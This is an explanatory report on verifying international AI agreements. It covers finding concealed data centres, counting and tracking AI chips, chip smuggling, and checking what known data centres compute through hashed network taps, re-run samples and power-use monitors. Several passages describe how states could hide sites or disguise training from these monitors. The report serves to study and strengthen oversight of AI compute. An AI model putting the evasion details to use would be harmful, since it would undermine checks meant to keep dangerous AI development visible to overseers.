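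The sample also included no data centres between 3.2 MW and 10 MW. The method's limit could lie anywhere in that gap, so 10 MW is a round number rather than a measured limit. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in open research.

A larger sample of the same kind would settle some of this, but it would not show how well the classifier finds concealed data centres. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy only on buildings whose purpose is already known, and the owner of a well-known data centre has no reason to disguise its cooling towers.

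### How Epoch AI finds data centres and estimates their size

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the largest public catalogue of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and then looks for it on satellite images. A search for one site sometimes turns up others, as when researchers looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Mississippi, they knew only which county Amazon had chosen, so they scanned it for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

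Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Substations can be harder to recognise in China, where they are often inside a separate building.

Once the researchers have found a site, they identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. Manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products tell them how much heat a unit of that type and size can remove. They then estimate the power of the computing equipment, or IT power:

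IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. The water flow in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted its model to fit some of the same sites it later used to check the model, so the error may be larger at unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying the type of cooling can make an estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious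 fans outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

To convert power into H100-equivalents, the researchers also need to know which chips are inside. If the owner has not disclosed this, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. This works for Google or Microsoft, but a government that hid a data centre would probably hide its chip purchases too.

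Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the catalogue, which then had 13 American sites. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, the catalogue gave the locations of about 15 per cent of known AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 the catalogue covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and the catalogue now has 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power.

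These percentages measure the catalogue's coverage, not a detection rate. Epoch AI gives priority to the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the missing half consists of data centres that nobody has hidden and that the researchers have not got round to. Its coverage tripled because it did more research. The 46 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many sites would be found if their owners tried to hide them. The average site in the catalogue has an IT power of 157 MW, over fifteen times the supposed detection limit, and Epoch AI warns that obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

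The catalogue is still mostly American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance it. In November it published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, which would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents. None of the five largest sites in the catalogue is in China. Researchers can usually check their estimates for American sites against permits and tax agreements, but these documents are often unavailable elsewhere. The world figure of 46 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how much of China's AI computing outsiders have located.

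### Recognising a site and searching a country

An intelligence agency looking for a secret data centre has to pick it out from every building in a country, which is much harder than deciding whether a given building is a data centre, as Clymer's classifier did. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report by a trained imagery analyst, studies two sites in detail and concludes that ordinary satellite images work best for data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Even at that size, a data centre can look so generic that it may be impossible to find without already knowing its location.

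The analyst had more success tracking construction, though this depended on knowing where to look. At the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, an image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of computer racks the building will hold.

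Searching from scratch is much harder because false leads can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of roughly the right size, five of which are hidden data centres, and a program recognises all five but also flags 1 per cent of the others by mistake. Analysts would then have about 1,000 false leads and five real ones. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, visiting every flagged building would take more than 55 years.

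Analysts would start with cheaper checks, such as comparing the flagged buildings with power records. If this second check also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, about ten false leads would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue for combining the two methods, since a data centre that looks like a normal building may still use a suspicious amount of power. But the errors overlap. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has fans outside and a flat demand for power, so both checks are likely to flag it. Each additional check also misses some of the real sites. If each independently finds 80 per cent of them, a site has only a 64 per cent chance of being flagged by both.

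The false-alarm rate therefore matters as much as the share of data centres a program recognises. A program that finds every site above 10 MW is of little use in a national search if it also flags one hotel in a hundred.

### Heat and electricity

A data centre with a disguised roof still gives off heat from its chips. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched by the British company SatVu in March 2026, can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this is probably enough to see useful signs of heat from data halls, chillers and substations. A building of 2,000 square metres would fill about 160 pixels of such an image, while a 12-metre container would fill two or three.

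SatVu says its camera works by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, DataCentreNews UK reports. Repeated images could show whether a building runs around the clock and when a finished data centre starts operating, both of which are hard to tell from ordinary photographs. But bakeries, steelworks and power stations are hot too. The federation lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Thermal imaging is a promising way to check a suspect building, but there are no published results yet on how well it finds unknown data centres.

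A rival's electricity company is unlikely to hand over its power records, and those records would not show a site with its own generators. Generating power on site was once unusual enough to attract attention, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that American policy may make it normal for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could in principle power 100,000 H100s from a source of that size.

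Private power plants can reveal a site in other ways. According to the federation, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis, where xAI had permits for 15. The turbines stood in neat rows with visible exhaust stacks. Leaving the grid would have removed the site from the utility's records but added equipment that satellites could see.

Meters work better once inspectors are on site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a trusted meter on a data centre's power supply and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

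### Underground sites, construction and insiders

An underground data centre has no roof for satellites to examine, but it still needs power and must release its heat. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans could help, but only if they are placed nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Other methods detect underground building work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that, by themselves, they may not distinguish a data centre from any other excavation.

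*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train models in an underwater data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Thermal cameras would be unlikely to find such a site except in very shallow or calm water. The best chance of discovery would come before the site was running, because few factories can make the pressure vessels and few ships can lay the power cables. Underground data centres are much easier to maintain than underwater ones and may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction is easier to pass off as something else.

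Construction is also the most revealing stage for data centres above ground. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it usually takes 18 to 30 months to get from the first plans to a working data centre. During that time, an agency can notice the land clearing, the new substation and the deliveries, and it can check archived images if it becomes suspicious later. A smaller data centre may leave no such traces, because its owner can install it in an existing commercial or industrial building.

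Informants may know things that satellites cannot see, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that social media posts could reveal a hidden building project. However, Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Informants are needed most at sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites fail to detect, but such sites would have fewer of them.

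### More computing from the same power

A detection limit based on cooling equipment is a limit on heat, and therefore on megawatts. How much computing fits below it depends on the chips. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave the growth in chip performance per watt as about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that held 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold

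10,000 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 41,000

three years later, with no change in its cooling towers or its electricity bill. Conversely, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 2.4 MW, less than the largest of the four sites that Clymer's classifier missed.

Efficiency has improved more slowly at actual data centres. A site that needs 130 MW for 100,000 H100s has about 770 per megawatt. The four largest American sites in Epoch AI's catalogue now have about 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and even the best of these sites is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 site, a gain that would have taken one year at the faster rate. If efficiency improved only by the same factor over the next three years, the 10 MW site would hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents, not 41,000.

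The faster rate may still prove right in the future. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW in September 2026 and projects 904,000 at 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Computing per megawatt would then grow about 1.65-fold a year. That is a forecast for one company's site, and a state without access to the best chips would do worse. Under either assumption, the amount of computing that fits inside a 10 MW building rises every year while better algorithms reduce the amount a dangerous project needs, so detection has to improve just to remain as effective as it is now.

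### Whether AI can find smaller sites

AI could examine images of every building in a country far more often than human analysts can. The Cipher Brief describes how an analyst could type a description of a suspicious structure and have a model search images of the whole globe for a match. Comparing a model's numerical summaries of the same place in two years can also reveal new construction. The article covers what such systems could do for intelligence agencies but includes no trial on data centres. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual", because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

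*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model trained to pick out likely AI sites among data centres from features such as power capacity, cooling system and rack density. The researchers treat the result as a way of gathering evidence, not as a firm classification. The features come from public disclosures, which the owner of a secret data centre would not make.

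AI would probably help most between about 1 and 10 MW, where a site may still differ slightly from a hospital or a cold store. A model that combined images with the time of construction, the size of the substation and the absence of lorries might detect differences that a person would overlook. Reducing false alarms would be just as valuable. Cutting the rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would leave ten false leads among 100,000 buildings instead of 1,000, few enough for inspectors to visit. There is much less to gain at 100 kW, because a container with a normal air conditioner looks the same however good the software is. A model trained on openly built data centres may also learn features that hidden ones lack.

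### A blind search for concealed sites

None of the existing evidence comes from people looking for data centres that others were trying to hide. A blind search would provide such evidence. One team would prepare concealed sites of several sizes and mix them with cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and other buildings that cause false alarms. A second team would have a fixed time to find the sites without knowing their number or locations. The organisers would publish how many sites of each size the searchers found, how long they took and how many other buildings they wrongly identified as data centres. If some searchers had only satellite images and others also had power records or informants, the results would show how much each source adds and how often searchers using different sources miss the same site.

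The test would need a fair number of sites. If searchers found all 29 test sites of a given size, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they can find at least nine in ten similar sites. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a 10 MW data centre costs about $380 million, including roughly $120 million for the building, land and utilities. Heaters could replace the chips, since satellites observe only the outside, but 29 new buildings would still cost about $3.5 billion. Disguising existing data centres would be far cheaper. A government could also ask its own imagery analysts to find its secured computing sites without telling them where to look, although a test that used only existing buildings would not show whether searchers can detect construction.

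A high score would prove less than a low one, because the organisers could not imitate everything a determined state would do over several years. But if the searchers missed most of the concealed 10 MW sites, a treaty could not rely on the same methods to find sites of that size, even if those methods had worked well on data centres that nobody had hidden.

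## Whether the world's AI chips can be counted

Hidden data centres are harder to find when they are smaller. Counting chips avoids this problem in principle, because a thousand missing chips leave the same gap in an inventory whether they are in one building or fifty. Many researchers would therefore track AI chips from the factory rather than search for the buildings that house them.

### From the factory to the data centre

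Counting the world's AI chips looks practical because very few companies can make the parts, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the logic with data. TSMC also joins logic and memory together, a step called packaging, on a scale no competitor comes close to. Governments could station inspectors at this handful of plants or, in the worst case, halt production.

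After the factory, a chip passes through many more hands.

| Stage | Record that someone could make | How the record could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the logic on silicon wafers | Number of wafers and of working chips | The factory reports good chips as defective |
| Packaging and testing | A serial number for each finished chip | Some chips leave before anyone registers them |
| Assembly into servers | Which chips went into which server | Repairs and spare parts make the list out of date |
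| Sale and shipping | Buyer, destination and customs papers | The buyer resells to someone else |
| Installation | An inspector compares serial numbers with the list | The owner shows only some of its sites |
| Resale or scrapping | Notice of transfer or proof of destruction | The owner reports a working chip as scrap |

Inspectors could compile a complete list of AI chips during the first two stages. They could check it against deliveries from the memory makers, since each chip model uses a fixed number of memory units. The weak point is sale and shipping, when servers reach traders and small cloud companies that no inspector has visited.

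Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip to a monitored data centre and refusing transfers elsewhere by default. They think no state can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A secret factory might become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a dangerous project, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

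The count can probably leave out phones and home computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful decentralised training run so far used AI chips and reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

### What the existing count covers

Most of this debate relies on figures from Epoch AI. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's quarterly revenue among its chip models, then uses their estimated prices to work out how many of each Nvidia sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

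Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data for the following account:

- The world's manufacturers had made 20.2 million frontier AI chips.
- Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them.
- Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Researchers could probably also trace much of the 4.5 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten use this reasoning to reach their rough upper limit of a million chips for the largest hidden site.

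These numbers are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI measures ownership in that unit. They are also consistent with an estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 per cent of that stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would now be around 60 million H100-equivalents. If the proportions have not changed, more than 13 million of these have no identified corporate owner, and about 3 million would still have none after further tracing.

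The number of chips not traced to known data centres limits the size of a hidden stock, since a chip in a known data centre can't also be in a secret one. It does not show that a hidden stock exists, because universities, small cloud companies that never publish their purchases, and warehouses of unsold servers hold some of these chips.

The limit is also uncertain because it is the difference between two large estimates. A 5 per cent error in the total of 20.2 million chips would change it by about a million, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for in the end. They also treat a chip as accounted for if its owner is known, even if nobody knows where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing, so a company whose purchases are public could still keep some of its chips at a secret site.

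### The estimate of 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, depends on a much more complete count. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

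This method assumes that both governments order their companies to open their records to inspection, that each lets in the other's auditors, and that the auditors can trace each chip from a customer record to its current location. Under those conditions 98.5 per cent is plausible, but it is a forecast, because nobody has yet tried such a search.

The missing 1.5 per cent could represent very different amounts of computing, depending on the stock and the date. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that growth continues at 3.3-fold a year.

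| Stock | Total in H100-equivalents | 1.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | About 30,000 |
| World, end of 2025 | 20.2 million | About 300,000 |
| World, December 2026 | About 60 million | About 900,000 |
| World, start of 2029 | About 730 million | About 11 million |

*Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5 per cent figure first to all existing chips and then to China's alone, but the missing chips need not be spread evenly between countries. If all 300,000 of the world's missing H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had been in China, they would have made up about 15 per cent of China's computing and filled 30 sites of 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to miss sites of that size if they are deliberately concealed.

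By 2029, 1.5 per cent could be more than half of all the AI computing that existed at the end of 2025. Whether that would be enough for a dangerous project depends on how far the public projects have advanced by then and how much compute such a project needs.

### Chips that went missing

Smuggling shows how often customer records are wrong about where chips are. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Diversion and resale* lists publicly alleged cases that add up to about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power.

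In the larger case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed the servers containing them on to China. The prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there, though other passages of the indictment suggest they believe most of the servers did. Epoch AI counts the case as about 80,000 chips.

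The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or been at sites that Nvidia did not check. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A chip-tracking system would routinely compare imports with the chips found on site, and here that comparison revealed a discrepancy of more than a third. But a system that recorded only the first owner of each chip would have listed all 136,000 as traced.

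To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It makes a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and the amounts they sell. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power, and at the upper end smuggled chips would provide most of it.

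Earlier studies reached broadly similar estimates. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone (range 20,000 to 800,000). But Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the CNAS study, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Outsiders can therefore discover some diversion without China's help, although usually after the chips have arrived.

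Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 he told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of an American investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls, but said it could not control how its chips move through the supply chain. Plan A would rely on Nvidia's records to find the chips that are not in large data centres.

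The smuggling estimate is more than twice the 300,000 H100-equivalents that would have been unlocated at the end of 2025 under Plan A's figure. This does not refute Plan A, because smugglers hide chips from American officials, and the eventual owners may have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government when selling them is legal within China. Many of the chips may also be in large data centres that inspectors could visit. China could declare the chips if it kept the agreement, but if it wanted to cheat, it would already have several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that are listed in foreign records as being in other countries or belonging to other owners.

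### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records also miss the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's figure for China seems to include these chips but leave out smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that known diversion equals about a quarter of what China legally imported or produced. This implies that those legal sources supplied a little over a million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million in the ownership data. If so, the smuggled chips must be counted elsewhere in the data, either among the unknown owners or under the first buyer's name.

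Chinese production is still small. American officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Chinese government wants far more. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a plan for a national network in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese, though Chinese factories may not be able to supply enough by the target date of 2028. As Chinese output grows, outsiders will depend more on estimates of the capacity of factories such as those run by SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker. An agreement could put auditors in those factories, as Plan A proposes, but only with Chinese consent.

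Export controls can make chips harder to count. A ban reduces the number of chips that China obtains, but it encourages smuggling and domestic production. Foreigners find these harder to track than licensed sales, which leave a record of the buyer. A government that wants both a lead over China and an accurate count therefore has to give up some of one for the other. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

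### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would extend the record beyond the first sale. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is within 200 km of the server and can't be in China.

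An owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive faster than a signal can travel, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy or the cable takes a roundabout route. The method also requires proof that the answer comes from the right chip. Usually the chip would sign the answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the check fails if someone extracts the key. A chip that stops answering is the hardest case, because it may be broken, in storage, disconnected for security reasons or hidden.

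Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some customers to use such a system. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the requirement applies outside the United States to "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines response times with operating data from the servers and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

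Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for its location checks. It also cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. With an error of that size, a check could confuse a data centre in Singapore with one across the border in Malaysia, though not with one in China. It could not distinguish a declared building from a secret one in the same city.

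Nvidia sets this requirement for its customers. The Commerce Department rules of 16 November, which Nvidia says it will implement worldwide, aim instead to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips abroad (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*). A location check does not reveal whose project a chip serves, because a developer in another country can use the chip over the internet.

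Checks under a treaty would also need a verifier that both sides trust. China is unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof of where American chips are, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei system.

### An audited baseline count

An inventory on a fixed date would replace most of these estimates. Chipmakers would report every AI chip they had produced, with serial numbers, and owners would declare which ones they had and where. Auditors would compare the two lists, check the production figures against deliveries of memory chips, and inspect a random sample of AI chips on site.

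The sample need not be large. If 1.5 per cent of the listed chips were missing, auditors who picked 200 at random would find all 200 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.985^200). Finding all 200 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 1.5 per cent were missing. A stricter audit, to rule out a gap of 10,000 chips in a world stock of 60 million, would need a sample of about 18,000. Auditors would have to reach each chip before the owner could bring one from another site to stand in for it. Each country would also need its own sample, since a gap that is a small share of the world's chips could be a large share of China's.

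Sampling tests only the chips on the list. If a factory never reported a chip, nobody would look for it, so auditors would also need the production records of TSMC, SMIC and the memory makers. Older chips would be the hardest to match to the records, because nobody planned to track them when they were sold.

Old chips' share of the world's computing capacity would fall quickly, however. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made from now on will provide about 70 per cent of it in one year and 91 per cent in two. Tracking only new chips would soon cover most of the total, even if auditors never found another old one. But a treaty that limited chip production would leave old chips with a larger share.

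The United States could start before any treaty by auditing its own companies' chip sales. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau keep track of sales of American chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. An American audit would show how many chips have disappeared between Nvidia and its customers' data centres. It could not show how many chips SMIC has made or where they went, and that part of the baseline would have to wait for China's agreement.

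## Whether outsiders can tell what a known data centre is doing

A government with a complete inventory of AI chips would know where each chip is and who owns it, but not what it is computing. The same chips can run a model for customers during the day and train a new one at night, and even their owner may not know which they are doing. Cloud companies rent out many AI chips, often under confidential contracts, and a tenant could split a training run among several companies so that none of them sees a large job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that catching such a tenant depends on each cloud company being able to recognise training on its own machines.

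Current proposals for checking what a data centre is computing go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could collect a large number of chips without inspectors knowing.

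Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adapts the idea to rival states. It assumes that the operator's government and all its companies may be cheating together, and that the verifier may be trying to steal secrets. The main checks under discussion differ in what they prove and what they put at risk.

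| Check | What a clean result shows | Secrets at risk | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed records | Nobody has changed the records since the operator made them | Very few, if only coded summaries leave the site | Network taps are common in business; versions for rival states need engineering trials |
| Re-running a random sample | The recorded work is what the operator says it is | Weights, code and customer data, inside a sealed room | Researchers have re-run small models |
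| Power meters and chip counters | The chips probably did nothing unlike the declared work | When and how heavily the site is working | Tests on single chips and small servers; whole sites only in simulation |
| Devices on or beside the chip | How much computing the chip did, and for which job | Potentially everything the chip handles | Some security features are on sale; none that rival states have agreed to trust |
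| Resident inspectors | Nobody has bypassed or moved the monitoring equipment | Layout, equipment and staff | Long practice in arms control, but not in AI data centres |

### Records that nobody can rewrite

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An operator can therefore commit to today's records without revealing them by giving the verifier a hash of them. If the verifier asks for the records next year, it can use the hash to check whether they have been changed.

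Cankaya would collect the hashes from the network, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips:

1. The operator divides its chips into groups, and the verifier puts a network tap on every connection that leaves a group. For chips that serve customers, a group could be as small as a few hundred.
2. The tap calculates hashes of all the data that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy of the same signal and can check that nothing else is leaving.
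3. The operator stores the data and lists what each part of it was, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.

An operator that can't produce matching data fails the check. If the data match, the verifier knows they are original, but the operator may still have described them falsely.

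Taps are already used outside AI. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for AI data centres in which processors check each other's hashes, so that no single processor has to be trusted by every party. Training is harder to tap than running models for customers because the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data. Either the tapped group of chips would have to be as large as the whole run, or the taps would have to sample the fastest connections in the building. Engineers are still investigating whether taps can sample those connections reliably.

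Data could also leave without passing a tap, for example as radio signals or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them entirely. At one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 500 years to leak. But that rate is also about 125 characters of text per second, enough to carry a model's answers out of the building.

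### Re-running a sample

The verifier can check a description by repeating the work. For inference, this means loading the declared model, giving it the recorded input and comparing the answers. For training, the developer can use a method called proof of learning, in which it saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier then starts from one saved point and repeats the steps to the next.

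Repeating a random sample of the recorded work is enough, as in an audit of chips. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent are false, it takes 3,000 checks, whatever the size of the site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a group of 1,000 of them could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 29 days. The group would do about 1 per cent of the site's work, so 300 checks during that month would probably expose it, provided its work was recorded under a false description. Sampling is much less likely to find a rare violation, such as a single forbidden use of a permitted model, and it can't find work that is missing from the records.

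Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts a repeat that agrees with the original within a set tolerance. But any tolerance leaves the operator some freedom to vary the output, and possibly to hide information in it. Cankaya would have the operator record the hardware, the software, the weights, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. These records are enough to reproduce the rounding exactly, as Cankaya has done for a model with 4 billion weights.

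The repetition would take place in a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three separate sets of computers would do the same calculation, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing would leave the room unless their results matched. Normally the verifier would learn only that the sample had passed. The room might hold no more than three racks of servers, but it would be the most sensitive place on the site, because the verifier's own computers would be handling the operator's weights and customer data. Even a deliberate malfunction could pass on one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

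Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. But frontier models are far larger, and *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes such proofs as still requiring a lot of computation and hard to use at scale when training large models.

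### What power use reveals

Work that is missing from the records still uses electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

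Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on servers with several chips. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest single-chip disguises when it had not been trained on them. The readings contain no weights or customer data. A cloud company can use them to check its tenants, who don't control the underlying machine, but a state that controls the machine could forge them unless the hardware prevents it.

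Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that checks whether a chip's power use looks like the declared work. The monitor learned only from recordings of permitted activity, so the verifier did not have to predict how an operator would disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recordings, the monitor may learn to accept training and never raise an alarm. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings closely.

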